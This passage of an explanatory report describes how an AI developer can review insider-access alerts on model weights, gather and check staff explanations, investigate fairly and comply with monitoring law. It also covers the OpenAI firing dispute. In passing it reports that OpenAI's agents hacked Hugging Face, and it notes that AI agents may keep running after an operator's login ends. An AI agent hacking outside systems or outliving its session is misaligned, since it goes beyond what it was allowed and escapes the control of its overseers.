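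*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports the best field result, for a system that looks for threats in customers' security data. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. That is far above anything in the calculations for insiders, probably in part because the system investigates incidents that other tools have already raised. Customers grade only a few of the alerts they receive, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks the system misses, because a missed attack produces no alert to grade. Legitimate work by administrators was one of the main causes of false alerts, and such work makes up much of what privileged staff do at an AI developer.

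Simulated data makes all of these systems look more reliable than they are. The simulated insiders follow a script, and their misuse comes in bursts that a model may learn to recognise without learning what the events mean. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result. Simulated companies also tend to lack the crashed training runs, informal shift swaps and forgotten scripts that cause so many false alerts at an AI developer. Planting tests in the developer's own logs avoids some of these problems because the surrounding innocent activity is real.

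When a model reviews alerts first, people may stop looking for what it missed. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 security team members and found that, as they delegated more to language models, their concern shifted from false alarms to unnoticed attacks. Reviewers can measure that risk by reading a random sample of the alerts the model closed. If they read 100 and find no mistakes, up to about 3% of the closed alerts could still be wrong. Alerts about weights are few enough that a person should read every one, whatever the model concludes.

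## What a documented explanation should contain

A reviewer who receives an alert has to find out why the person used the access, and two written accounts can help. The justification is the reason an operator gives before getting access. The explanation is the account the operator gives, with evidence, after software has flagged the access, and it will be short if the justification was good.

An explanation should be specific enough to check against the session log. When Engineer 2041 asked for access to repair a crashed training run on a Sunday night, she could have written: "Ticket 9120, run crashed at 10:51 UTC. I need to read its last checkpoint to restart it on the training cluster. About 2 terabytes, under an hour." The log shows that she read that checkpoint and sent 1.8 terabytes to the training cluster in 42 minutes. Software can compare the two, and she could answer any question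 about the session in a sentence. If she had written only "debugging", she would have to answer from memory, perhaps weeks later.

A thief can prepare a false justification before a session, but it is also harder to tailor than an explanation written afterward, because he does not yet know which part of the session will look odd.

A US court made a similar argument about the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect foreigners' communications abroad, and FBI staff may search them for an American's name only if specific facts suggest they will find foreign intelligence. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, recounts that in 2018 the court supervising these searches favoured making staff write down those facts before they saw any results.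 The court thought this would help overseers and make staff consider the rule. The FBI introduced the requirement in 2019, but serious violations continued, including a batch of searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This suggests that requiring staff to give a reason does little if nobody checks it.

### The fields, and who fills them in

| Field | What it contains | Who supplies it |
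|---|---|---|
| Event | Account, system, start and end times, and the signal that raised the alert | Records |
| Task | The work the access was for, and who assigned it | The person, and the assigner confirms it |
| Why this person | The role, shift or request that made it their job | The person, and the reviewer checks the roster and schedule |
| Why this time | The crash, deadline or queue that set the hour | The person, and the reviewer checks alarms and job logs |
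| Why this level of access | Why a narrower permission would not have worked | The person, and the system's owner judges the answer |
| What the person read, copied or changed | Files, amounts and destinations | Records |
| Independent evidence | A ticket, an automatic page to the on-call engineer, or the approver's confirmation | The reviewer, who looks it up |
| Reviewer | Name and date | The reviewer |
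| Decision | The finding, with a reason | The reviewer |
| Fix | Any change to a system, roster or rule, with an owner and a due date | The reviewer and the system's owner |

The staff member should state the purpose of the access, because no log contains it. Details that logs do contain, such as times and file names, should come from the logs, because people may misremember them or lie about them.

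Evidence is independent only if someone or something other than the person explaining the access created it. A ticket that an engineer opened in her own name after the copy began is another statement from her. The reviewer should also contact the approver using the staff directory, because an intruder who controls the engineer's account could forward a convincing message.

The form can arrive with the event already filled in, which saves honest people time. But the reviewer should withhold the record of what the person copied and where it went until the person has answered, because a thief who saw the log would write a story to fit it. Staff may see this as a trap, so the form should state that the reviewer will compare their answers with the records and that small mistakes about times are normal.

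If an AI agent did the work, the person explains the instructions and the records show what the agent did with them.

### Three alerts, explained badly and well

Any of the three signals can produce an alert that the flagged person explains only as "debugging". The table compares that answer with an adequate one for three cases at the hypothetical developer. In the first, Engineer 2041 had swapped shifts without updating the on-call calendar, so the software treated her night repair as unexplained. In the second, a copy started 45 minutes after an engineer's access window closed. In the third, a tester who was not on the weights roster read a whole checkpoint.

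| | Unusual hour | Outside the window | Outside the named roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor version | "Debugging." | "Debugging, ran over." | "Debugging an eval." |
| Task and who assigned it | Restart a crashed run, after an automatic page | Copy a checkpoint to the test cluster, for her team lead | Find out why a model's scores fell, for the head of evaluations |
| Why this person | She took a colleague's shift on Friday | She maintains the test cluster | She wrote the test |
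| Why this time | The run crashed at 02:51 local time | She submitted the copy at 15:40 and it queued for 70 minutes | Ordinary working day |
| Why this access | Restarting the run meant reading its last checkpoint | The test needs the full model | The test reads the model's internal values, which queries don't return |
| Records | 1.8 terabytes to the training cluster | 1.8 terabytes to the test cluster | 1.8 terabytes to the evaluation cluster |
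| Independent evidence | Crash alarm, and the colleague confirms the swap | The queue's log shows 15:40, and the team lead confirms the task | An evaluation plan that predates the access, and the head of evaluations confirms it |
| Finding | Authorised and verified | System fault | Innocent, but a rule was broken |
| Fix | Update the calendar, and make swaps easier to enter | Make the store refuse reads after the window, and give queued jobs their own credential | Add her to the roster or remove her access |

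The poor versions may all be true, but a thief could write the same words, so they shouldn't change a reviewer's estimate of the odds of misuse. A reviewer can test an explanation by asking whether it would fit a different session. "Debugging" would fit almost any session at the company, while the first adequate version fits only one night, one run and one engineer.

In the third case, the head of evaluations broke the rule by giving a tester work with model weights before adding her to the roster. The alert had the tester's name on it, so the closing note should state that the head of evaluations made the mistake.

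### A convincing explanation that fails

A specific, technical explanation can still be false. Suppose an engineer on the weights roster copies a checkpoint to a debugging cluster at 22:15 on a Thursday. His access window is open, but he rarely works at that hour and has never used that cluster. He explains, "Run 88 crashed with a memory error. I copied its latest checkpoint to the debugging cluster, reproduced the error and deleted the copy." The reviewer then checks each claim.

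| Claim | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run 88 crashed | Crash alarm at 21:40 | True |
| The repair was his to do | On-call schedule and ticket | A colleague was on call, restarted the run at 22:05 and closed the ticket |
| He copied run 88's latest checkpoint | Session log | He copied the final checkpoint of a different, finished model |
| He reproduced the error | The cluster's job log | No job opened the files |
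| He deleted the copy | Storage log | True, at 23:50 |

The two true claims, that the run had crashed and that the copy was gone, are the easiest to check and the least useful for judging his purpose. A reviewer who confirmed only those two would have closed the alert.

The contradictions still don't prove theft. He may not have seen that his colleague had fixed the run. He may then have typed the wrong run number, noticed the mistake when the copy finished, deleted the copy, and been too embarrassed to say so. The reviewer should first check that the cluster's job log was working that evening by looking for other people's jobs in it. The most useful record is the cluster's outgoing traffic. If the copy took 42 minutes, as Engineer 2041's did, it finished at 22:57 and sat on the cluster for 53 minutes, long enough to move all of it elsewhere at the same speed.

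### Four findings

| Finding | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and verified | Independent evidence supports the task, the person, the time and the access | Close the alert |
| Innocent, but a rule was broken | The purpose was legitimate, but someone skipped a step | Close it, tell whoever skipped the step, and correct the record |
| System fault | A control, roster or log failed | Close it for the person and open a repair ticket |
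| Unexplained | Evidence is missing or contradicts the account | Escalate by a fixed deadline |

None of these findings is "misuse", because a review of records seldom establishes motive. Finding misuse requires a case with interviews and a chance for the person to respond. The middle two findings often apply together, as they did for the tester, whose access came from a badly nested group.

UNC Health, an American hospital network, uses a simpler test. According to its *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*, the privacy office follows up every alert about staff opening patient records and takes no further action if the access had a work-related purpose. This is fair to the employee, but at an AI developer it would leave faults in place. The engineer whose copy started late had a work-related purpose, so no further action would be taken and the checkpoint store would go on accepting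 late copies.

A short message takes almost no effort to send and may be enough when someone breaks a rule for the first time. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that an email after a first unauthorised access to patient data was 95% effective in preventing repeats. The trial did not assign staff to groups at random, and hospital employees who open records without authorisation may be curious rather than confused, so the figure may not apply to staff at AI developers.

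An alert can remain unexplained for reasons unrelated to the person. The manager who assigned the task may have left the company, or a log may have failed. How much suspicion an unexplained alert justifies depends on the rule that raised it. Suppose reviews clear 80% of innocent alerts and wrongly clear 10% of real ones. The strict rule described earlier raises about 11 alerts a year, one of them real. After review, about two innocent alerts and 0.9 real ones remain unexplained, so each has about a 30% chance of being misuse. That is above the 17% at which opening a case was worthwhile in the earlier example. The looser detector raises about 210 alerts, of which about 42 innocent ones and 1.4 real ones would remain unexplained. Each would have about a 3% chance of being misuse, so the reviewer should search more records rather than open a case.

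The developer should set deadlines before any alert arrives, so that nobody has to decide how long to wait for a friend or a senior colleague. For access to model weights, the reviewer could ask for an explanation the same day and allow two working days for an answer. Meanwhile, the approval system grants the person no new access to the weight store, and the request for an explanation says that this applies to everyone who receives one. For less sensitive systems, five working days is enough. If the alert is still unexplained at the deadline, it goes to the head of the insider-risk team, who has two more days to open a case, order a wider search or close the alert as unexplained with a written reason. If the person is on leave, the answer is due later, but the records check goes ahead.

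The law requires the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days of the search. That deadline may suit privacy protection, but it would be far too slow for a stolen model. xAI says it took 17 days to notice the copying it attributes to Li, and by then he had resigned.

Unexplained findings should expire, perhaps after a year. People whose work leaves few records will collect more of these findings than their colleagues, and a long list could look like a pattern of misconduct when it only reflects the kind of work they do.

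### Letting software find the reason

A company can't ask staff to explain every access, but software can look for the reason in existing records. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried this at the University of Michigan Health System, where 12,000 staff opened or changed patient records about 4.5 million times in a week.

Their software uses explanation templates. A template is a database query that looks for a chain of records leading from the patient whose file someone opened back to the person who opened it. The shortest chains have two links, one from the patient to a record such as an appointment and one from that record to the member of staff:

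log.patient = appointment.patient and appointment.doctor = log.user

If Dr Dave opened Alice's file and she had an appointment with him, the query finds a match, and the software can print the reason as a sentence. If her appointment was with someone else, the query finds no match and the access stays unexplained. A template can also include other conditions, such as requiring one event to come before another.

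Four simple templates explained 90% of a week's accesses to patient files at one hospital: an appointment with the person opening the file, a visit, a document that person wrote, or an earlier access by the same person to the same file. Earlier access explained most of these. Among first accesses, the other three templates explained only about 11%, although 75% of those accesses concerned patients with some recorded event. The hospital's appointment table listed the doctor but not the nurses, so the appointment template could not explain the nurses' accesses.

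Fabbri and LeFevre filled that gap with software that grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' files. The groups looked realistic. One matched the cancer centre, and another matched psychiatric care, including medical students on rotation there that week. A template could then explain a nurse's access by the patient's appointment with a colleague in the same group. With these groups, the system explained over 94% of accesses on the test day.

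Broad templates can explain too much. Fabbri and LeFevre measured this by adding an equal number of invented accesses, which paired staff and patients at random, and calculating what share of the explained accesses were real. This share, the precision, was above 90% for the broad groups with appointments, visits and documents. It fell to 66% at the same level of grouping when they added laboratory, medication and radiology orders, which means about one invented access was explained for every two real ones.

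Even this was an easy test, because staff opened files in only about 0.03% of possible staff-patient pairs, so a random pair rarely matches anything. A real snoop is more likely to look up a colleague, a neighbour or perhaps a patient on the same ward. The repeat-access template is an even weaker defence, because a snoop's first visit would explain the second.

Simple reasons explain far fewer of the accesses that already look suspicious. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that five such reasons explained only 16% to 43% of accesses that hospital rules had flagged as high-risk, such as staff opening a co-worker's record. That range is a better guide for an AI developer than 94%. If shifts and tickets explained nine in ten of the 416 night sessions a year that involve a sensitive action, as assumed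 earlier, 42 would remain. At the hospital rates, between 237 and 349 would remain, or about five to seven a week. A reviewer could still manage that, but it is much more work than reviewing less than one a week.

The method can transfer to AI infrastructure if the developer keeps the right records. Useful templates might be:

| Chain of records | What it explains |
|---|---|
| Person → on-call shift covering the time → alarm on a run → checkpoint of that run | A night repair |
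| Person → ticket that someone else opened → run named in the ticket → its checkpoint | Planned work |
| Person → job submitted inside an approved window → file the job reads | A copy that started late because it queued |
| Person → evaluation plan → model named in the plan | A tester's access |

A documented explanation should link the engineer to the particular file opened, because an on-call shift alone would explain anything the engineer opened that night. Explanation templates also need conditions on the amount and destination of the data, because a ticket to restart a run doesn't explain copying data to a laptop. For model weights, the developer should drop the template that accepts a person's earlier access as the explanation for a new one.

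Research produces fewer records than hospital care. A hospital needs appointments and prescriptions to treat patients, but two researchers may agree on an experiment over lunch without writing it down. The developer should therefore expect to explain a smaller share of accesses than a hospital can, particularly at first. A researcher can also open her own ticket, while a doctor's appointments usually depend on a patient and a booking desk.

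Unexplained accesses will probably cluster in teams that serve the whole organisation. At Michigan, the four departments with the most unexplained accesses were a nursing service that helps with intravenous lines across the hospital, anaesthesiology, health information management, and the paging service. At an AI developer, the equivalents are probably storage administrators and security staff. If one team keeps producing unexplained accesses, the company should first look for a missing data source. Fabbri and LeFevre later did this by adding patients' diagnoses, in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012).

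Templates work best on events that another rule has already flagged. If 400 operators each generate 500 events a day and software explains 94% of them, 12,000 a day remain, far more than anyone could read. Templates also explain only why someone opened a file, not what they did with it afterwards. A simple template based on Ding's job at Google would have explained much of his copying.

### Reason codes

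A reason code is a fixed label that software can count and compare, unlike free text. Google Cloud attaches one to each entry in the logs that show customers what Google staff did with their data, and its *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* defines five codes.

| Reason | Meaning | What a customer could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-initiated support | The customer asked for help | Its own support case number |
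| Google-initiated service | Google is diagnosing or repairing a suspected fault | Little, because Google withholds its internal ticket numbers |
| Response to a production alert | Google is keeping services running or recovering from an outage | A known outage, if there was one |
| Google-initiated review | Google is checking for security problems, fraud, abuse or compliance | Usually nothing |
| Third-party data request | Google is answering a legal request | Legal papers, if the customer has them |

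An entry also gives the time, the file or other resource, the employee's job family and location, and any approval from the customer. A shared identifier links every access made for the same reason. AI developers should copy that feature because it would let a reviewer add up all the data someone had read under one ticket. An entry marked as a data read means the employee had permission to read customer data, but they may not have read any. Emergency access can appear as automatically approved. Actions by AI support agents are marked with a particular job title.

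A reason code is most useful when the reader can check it against a record. A Google customer can look up the case number given with a support code, but can't check a code for an internal repair. A developer reviewing its own staff holds both kinds of record, so it can require a reference with every code: an alarm number for a repair, a plan for an evaluation, a case number for a security inquiry. The approval system should reject a request if the reference doesn't exist or concerns a different system. It also needs an "other" code with free text, or staff with unusual work will pick a false one.

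Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*, a separate list for requests to use customers' encryption keys, includes a code for access from the customer's own account in suspicious circumstances, such as after a Google administrator has reset the root-access account. An AI developer could have its software, rather than the operator, add a similar mark when the help desk has reset the operator's password or security key in the past week. The reviewer would then know that somebody else may be using the account.

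### How explanations decay

The explanations staff give in forms like these get less informative over time. In *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, Alassia, Benítez and colleagues studied 20.5 million accesses over a year at a hospital in Buenos Aires. Rules cleared 85% of them automatically. For the rest, a window asked staff to choose a reason or type one. Staff typed more than a million reasons, and 52% were nonsense or acronyms that the researchers couldn't interpret. In the second half of the year fewer people typed anything, and the researchers suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks and which nobody verified.

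The typed reasons were still useful because they included legitimate uses that the rules had missed. Nutrition staff accounted for 19%, referrals for 12% and billing for another 12%, and the hospital added these cases to its rules. A developer should read its "other" entries for the same purpose, since turning each common reason into a rule avoids thousands of unnecessary questions.

Police searches of licence-plate cameras in the United States show what happens when people have an incentive to be vague. In a dataset of 11.4 million nationwide searches on the camera network run by the company Flock, more than 14% gave only the word "investigation" as the reason, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. After a search for a woman who had had an abortion became a scandal, Flock began blocking certain search terms in some states. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's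 Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that officers found the system accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which let officers pick an acceptable answer whether or not it was accurate. Officers can also make up case numbers, according to the ACLU. These problems are a strong objection to reason fields that nobody checks, but a weaker one where software can look up the case and compare it with the search.

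Staff can also be penalized for honest explanations. The ACLU quotes text messages in which an officer complained of losing access after the word "immigration" in a search drew attention to an account. If engineers get into more trouble for admitting they forgot a time limit than for writing "debugging", many will soon write "debugging" whatever the real reason.

Exceptions also become less informative when staff use them routinely. Many hospitals let staff open a record without normal approval in an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through this kind of self-authorisation. At that rate, emergency access was plainly part of ordinary work, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from its use.

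The remedy is for a second reviewer to pick 30 closed alerts at random each month, repeat the lookups, and record whether the evidence supports the finding. If one in ten closed records is bad, a sample of 30 will include at least one about 96% of the time. If only one in 50 is bad, the chance drops to 45%, and the reviewer would need about 150 records to reach 95%. Software can screen all the records for cruder faults, such as a justification identical to the person's last five or an approval given three seconds after the request. The sample should include accesses that templates explained, because nobody else will look at those.

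The FBI's recent record suggests that checking works, though the checks came with several other reforms. In 2021 the supervising court doubted that picking a reason from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. The FBI and Congress then added advance approval, clearer training and a review of every search for an American. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that Justice Department lawyers found 127 violations in 9,089 such searches (1.4%) in the year to April 2025. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard itself, 37 did so because of typing errors. Two other searches relied on expired approvals. The lawyers also drew a random sample of 498 searches that staff had labelled as not involving Americans and found four violations, including two searches for Americans with the wrong label. Reviewing only the searches that staff had marked as sensitive would have missed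 these violations. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) later reported 98.9% compliance.

Over the same years FBI staff ran fewer searches. The Inspector General did not establish why, but heard from several officials who feared that colleagues were skipping searches they ought to run. An AI developer could cause similar avoidance. An engineer who expects a long form after every night repair may leave a crashed run until morning, while its chips sit idle. Most of the form should therefore be filled in from records, and the part she writes should take a minute or two.

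## Running the investigation and treating staff fairly

If an alert about model weights still has no good explanation by its deadline, the head of the insider-risk team may open a case on a named colleague. The hypothetical developer has one such alert, about the engineer who copied a finished model to a debugging cluster at 22:15 on a Thursday and said he was repairing run 88. The company has to find out what he was doing without giving him time to destroy evidence if he is a thief, or treating him as a criminal if he is honest.

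### From alert to closure

| Step | Who decides | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Check records the company already holds | Reviewer | The rule that raised the alert, the records searched, and any search that failed |
| Test for a stolen account | Reviewer, with the on-call security engineer | Devices, locations, and how the reviewer reached the account holder |
| Preserve evidence | Reviewer; a company lawyer for anything beyond company systems | What the reviewer copied, when, its hash, and who has held it since |
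| Ask for an explanation | Reviewer | The question as asked, the answer in the person's own words, and the deadline |
| Limit access | On-call security engineer for a live session; head of the insider-risk team for anything longer | Which permissions, why those, and the date the limit ends |
| Open a case | Head of the insider-risk team, with legal and personnel staff | The allegation, and the evidence for and against it |
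| Interview, and decide on discipline | A manager who took no part in the investigation | Notes with the person's corrections, the finding, and the reasons |
| Refer to the police | General counsel, who informs the board | The suspected offence and the material the company gave to the police |
| Close and correct | Head of the insider-risk team, after a second reviewer has read the file | The finding, everyone who knew of the suspicion, and every record corrected |

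The records check does the engineer almost no harm if he is innocent. It covers the session, the days around it and the systems the session touched. It doesn't cover his email, which should require an open case and a lawyer's approval. If the cluster's log of outgoing traffic was working and shows no large transfer before he deleted the copy, he almost certainly didn't steal the model over the network. If 1.8 terabytes went to an unknown address, the reviewer should phone the head of the team that night.

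His written explanation doesn't prove that he ran the session, since an intruder in his account could have typed it. The reviewer compares the session's device, security key and network location with his usual ones, then phones him on the number in the staff directory. If he was at dinner at 22:15 and knows nothing about a copy, the company cancels his sessions and keys and treats him as the victim. The company should make these checks early because a guilty employee may also claim that someone stole his account, and he can tailor that claim more easily once he knows what the company has found.

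Before anyone asks probing questions, the reviewer copies the relevant logs to storage the engineer can't reach and suspends the logs' automatic deletion. Ding deleted thousands of files from his laptop after Google suspended his access. If the engineer's laptop may hold evidence, a specialist should copy the whole disk before anyone browses it, because opening files can change their dates.

Personal phones need more caution because the company doesn't own them. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to reveal personal messages and accounts, unless the employer reasonably believes the material is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Even then, a lawyer's request for particular messages is less intrusive than a demand to unlock the phone in front of security staff.

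The request for an explanation should be neutral: "Your account used the checkpoint store on Thursday evening. What was the work, and who asked for it?" Any limits on access should match the evidence. While the alert is unexplained, the engineer gets no new access to weights, under the company's existing rule for such alerts. If data has left the company, the company should suspend his accounts, keys, laptop and badge together, along with any AI agents working for him, since an agent may keep running after his login closes. The company should keep him on full pay and tell his colleagues only that he is away. Any limit lapses after five working days unless the head of the team renews it in writing. An on-call security engineer who sees weights leaving the company should stop the session at once and justify doing so the next morning.

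Legal and personnel staff should join when the case opens, while they can still change how it runs. The engineer should receive the allegation in writing, with the files, the date and the rule he may have broken, so that he can answer it. The company's lawyer should tell him that she represents the company, not him. In the UK he would have a legal right to bring a colleague or union representative to a disciplinary hearing, and companies elsewhere can offer the same.

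The general counsel should refer a case to the police when there is evidence of a crime, and sooner if someone may still have the model weights. Nobody should threaten a referral to get an explanation. Once a criminal inquiry is possible, an innocent person may stop answering questions on a lawyer's advice, so the company can infer little from silence. The police may also want the company to postpone its own interviews.

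If the engineer is cleared, the company should send him a letter with the finding and restore his access the same day, and the head of the team should tell everyone who knew of the suspicion that it was wrong. If the investigation finds misconduct, the company should give him the reasons in writing and let him appeal to someone new to the case. The file should also record the company's own faults, such as a cluster that accepts copies of any model.

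### Alerts about executives, security staff and the investigators

Investigators can hide their own misuse or pursue grudges, so who receives an alert has to depend on whom it concerns. At the hypothetical developer, alerts about the insider-risk team's accounts already go to the general counsel. Alerts about the general counsel or any executive should go to a board committee that can hire an outside law firm, because staff depend on those people for their pay and budgets. Software should send these alerts automatically, because a reviewer who had to decide whether to report the chief executive might delay.

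Smaller conflicts of interest are more common. A reviewer may be the flagged person's friend, former partner or rival for a promotion, or someone that person has complained about. The reviewer should state the conflict in writing and pass the alert to someone else. If the alert concerns a fault in a system that the security team runs, engineers from another team should judge whether the person or the system caused it.

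Reviewers also need monitoring because they can search everyone else's records. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency told a senator that the agency had confirmed 12 cases of staff deliberately misusing its surveillance systems since 2003. In one case, on his first day of access, a man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An AI developer should require a case or alert number for every search of staff records, log the search where the reviewer can't edit it, and have someone outside the team check a random sample each month. The same rules should apply to any AI model that searches the records, and the developer should record who instructed it.

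### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows what happens when a company can't or won't explain its findings. The company fired AI safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The fullest account of the inquiry is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for a leak. It suspected that three of its researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also contracted Greenblatt to help investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked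 the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

Each researcher gives a different reason for the dismissal. The table combines the Journal's reporting, public posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), and the letter to OpenAI's safety committees in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

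| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the inquiry |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt, removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed |
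| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | The executive had delegated the access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work.

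OpenAI denies that. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes its 9 October statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries a longer text, in which OpenAI describes a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and calls itself "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

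Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated and fired the three, that some of them used disappearing messages, and that Wang had access to the executive's mailbox. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with that access itself. It said it had not approved Signal, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the firings. None of these statements identifies the information, the recipient or the policy at issue. The researchers add that a rumour about a board memo was circulating and that nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

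Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company, even a sceptic accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical or practical reasons for not publishing its evidence. Those reasons don't explain why it would keep the details from the people it was accusing. If the researchers' account is accurate, they never had a specific allegation to answer, and an honest mistake by the investigators would have gone uncorrected.

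The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If 90% of leakers and 60% of honest safety researchers used it, its likelihood ratio would be 1.5. In the earlier example, even a records check required a ratio of about 52. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared an honest person. Separately, a company can reasonably forbid staff to use unapproved apps for work. Whether breaking that rule deserves dismissal depends on how clear the rule was and how the company treated other staff who broke it.

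Mail logs could largely settle the dispute about Wang. They should show how many of the executive's messages she opened and when, and the help desk should have a record of her request to remove the access. If she opened one message by mistake after IT had ignored that request, it would be a system fault, but opening dozens over several months would need a much better explanation.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack had caused wide public alarm, and the company was judging how its own staff had talked to METR. A company in that position should have someone independent of the managers concerned, such as a board committee, review the evidence before it fires anyone. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did this.

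### Channels for evaluators and safety concerns

Staff often learn of safety problems before outsiders can. Constantin reports that lawmakers, citing The New York Times, said two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. An insider-risk programme meant to protect secrets removes a safeguard if it makes such people afraid to speak.

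Anthropic has published a fairly clear rule on what staff can share with one group of outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, which an engineer can check before a conversation.

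OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it is still developing the programme. The rule helps protect confidential information, but employees couldn't use this route to raise a concern about their own manager without the company finding out. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another assessor's terms. Disputes over access go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a board committee, and the assessor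 can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. Employees also need a way to reach such a committee without going through their managers first. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

A developer can protect staff contact with evaluators, regulators and lawyers without giving up monitoring. It should list the evaluators staff may talk to, the subjects that are off limits and the messaging tool to use, so that nobody needs a private app. Such contact shouldn't count as a warning sign, and the insider-risk team shouldn't read those messages unless someone outside management approves it. If someone under investigation raised a safety concern in the past year, a board committee should ask whether the company would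 have opened the case without it. These protections don't give staff immunity, so an engineer who copies weights to a personal drive still has to explain the copy, even if he wrote to an evaluator the same day.

### The law on monitoring and whistleblowing

The leading European case on employers reading staff messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then fired him for personal use. The court's Grand Chamber held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life. The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it had warned him that it might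 read his messages.

The judges told national courts to ask whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what consequences the employee faced, and what safeguards existed. They treated reading the content of messages as more serious than recording that someone sent them. By that test, logs of who opened a checkpoint store are fairly easy to defend, but reading an engineer's conversations with an internal AI assistant is harder to defend, particularly if she also asks it about her health.

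Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras over its checkouts for ten days after a manager had found large losses. The court relied on the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and the scale of the losses, and warned that a slight suspicion wouldn't be enough.

Under the UK Information Commissioner's 2023 data-protection guidance on monitoring workers, employers must have a lawful basis, tell workers what they collect and why, and assess the risks first if these are likely to be high. They should monitor in secret only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime, with approval from senior management and for a limited time. Since early 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations use personal data where necessary to detect or investigate crime without separately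 weighing their interest against the person's. This should help employers investigate a suspected theft of model weights, but it is a poor basis for recording everybody's login habits.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a specific purpose for monitoring staff and to collect only the data that purpose needs. Consent is rarely a valid legal basis for this because staff can't freely refuse their employer. Staff can ask for the data held about them, which may include a reviewer's notes, so reviewers should write notes they could defend. The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, so nobody should be suspended on a model's verdict alone. National rules add to this. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour. The EU's AI Act classes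 AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, though the duties for such systems don't apply yet.

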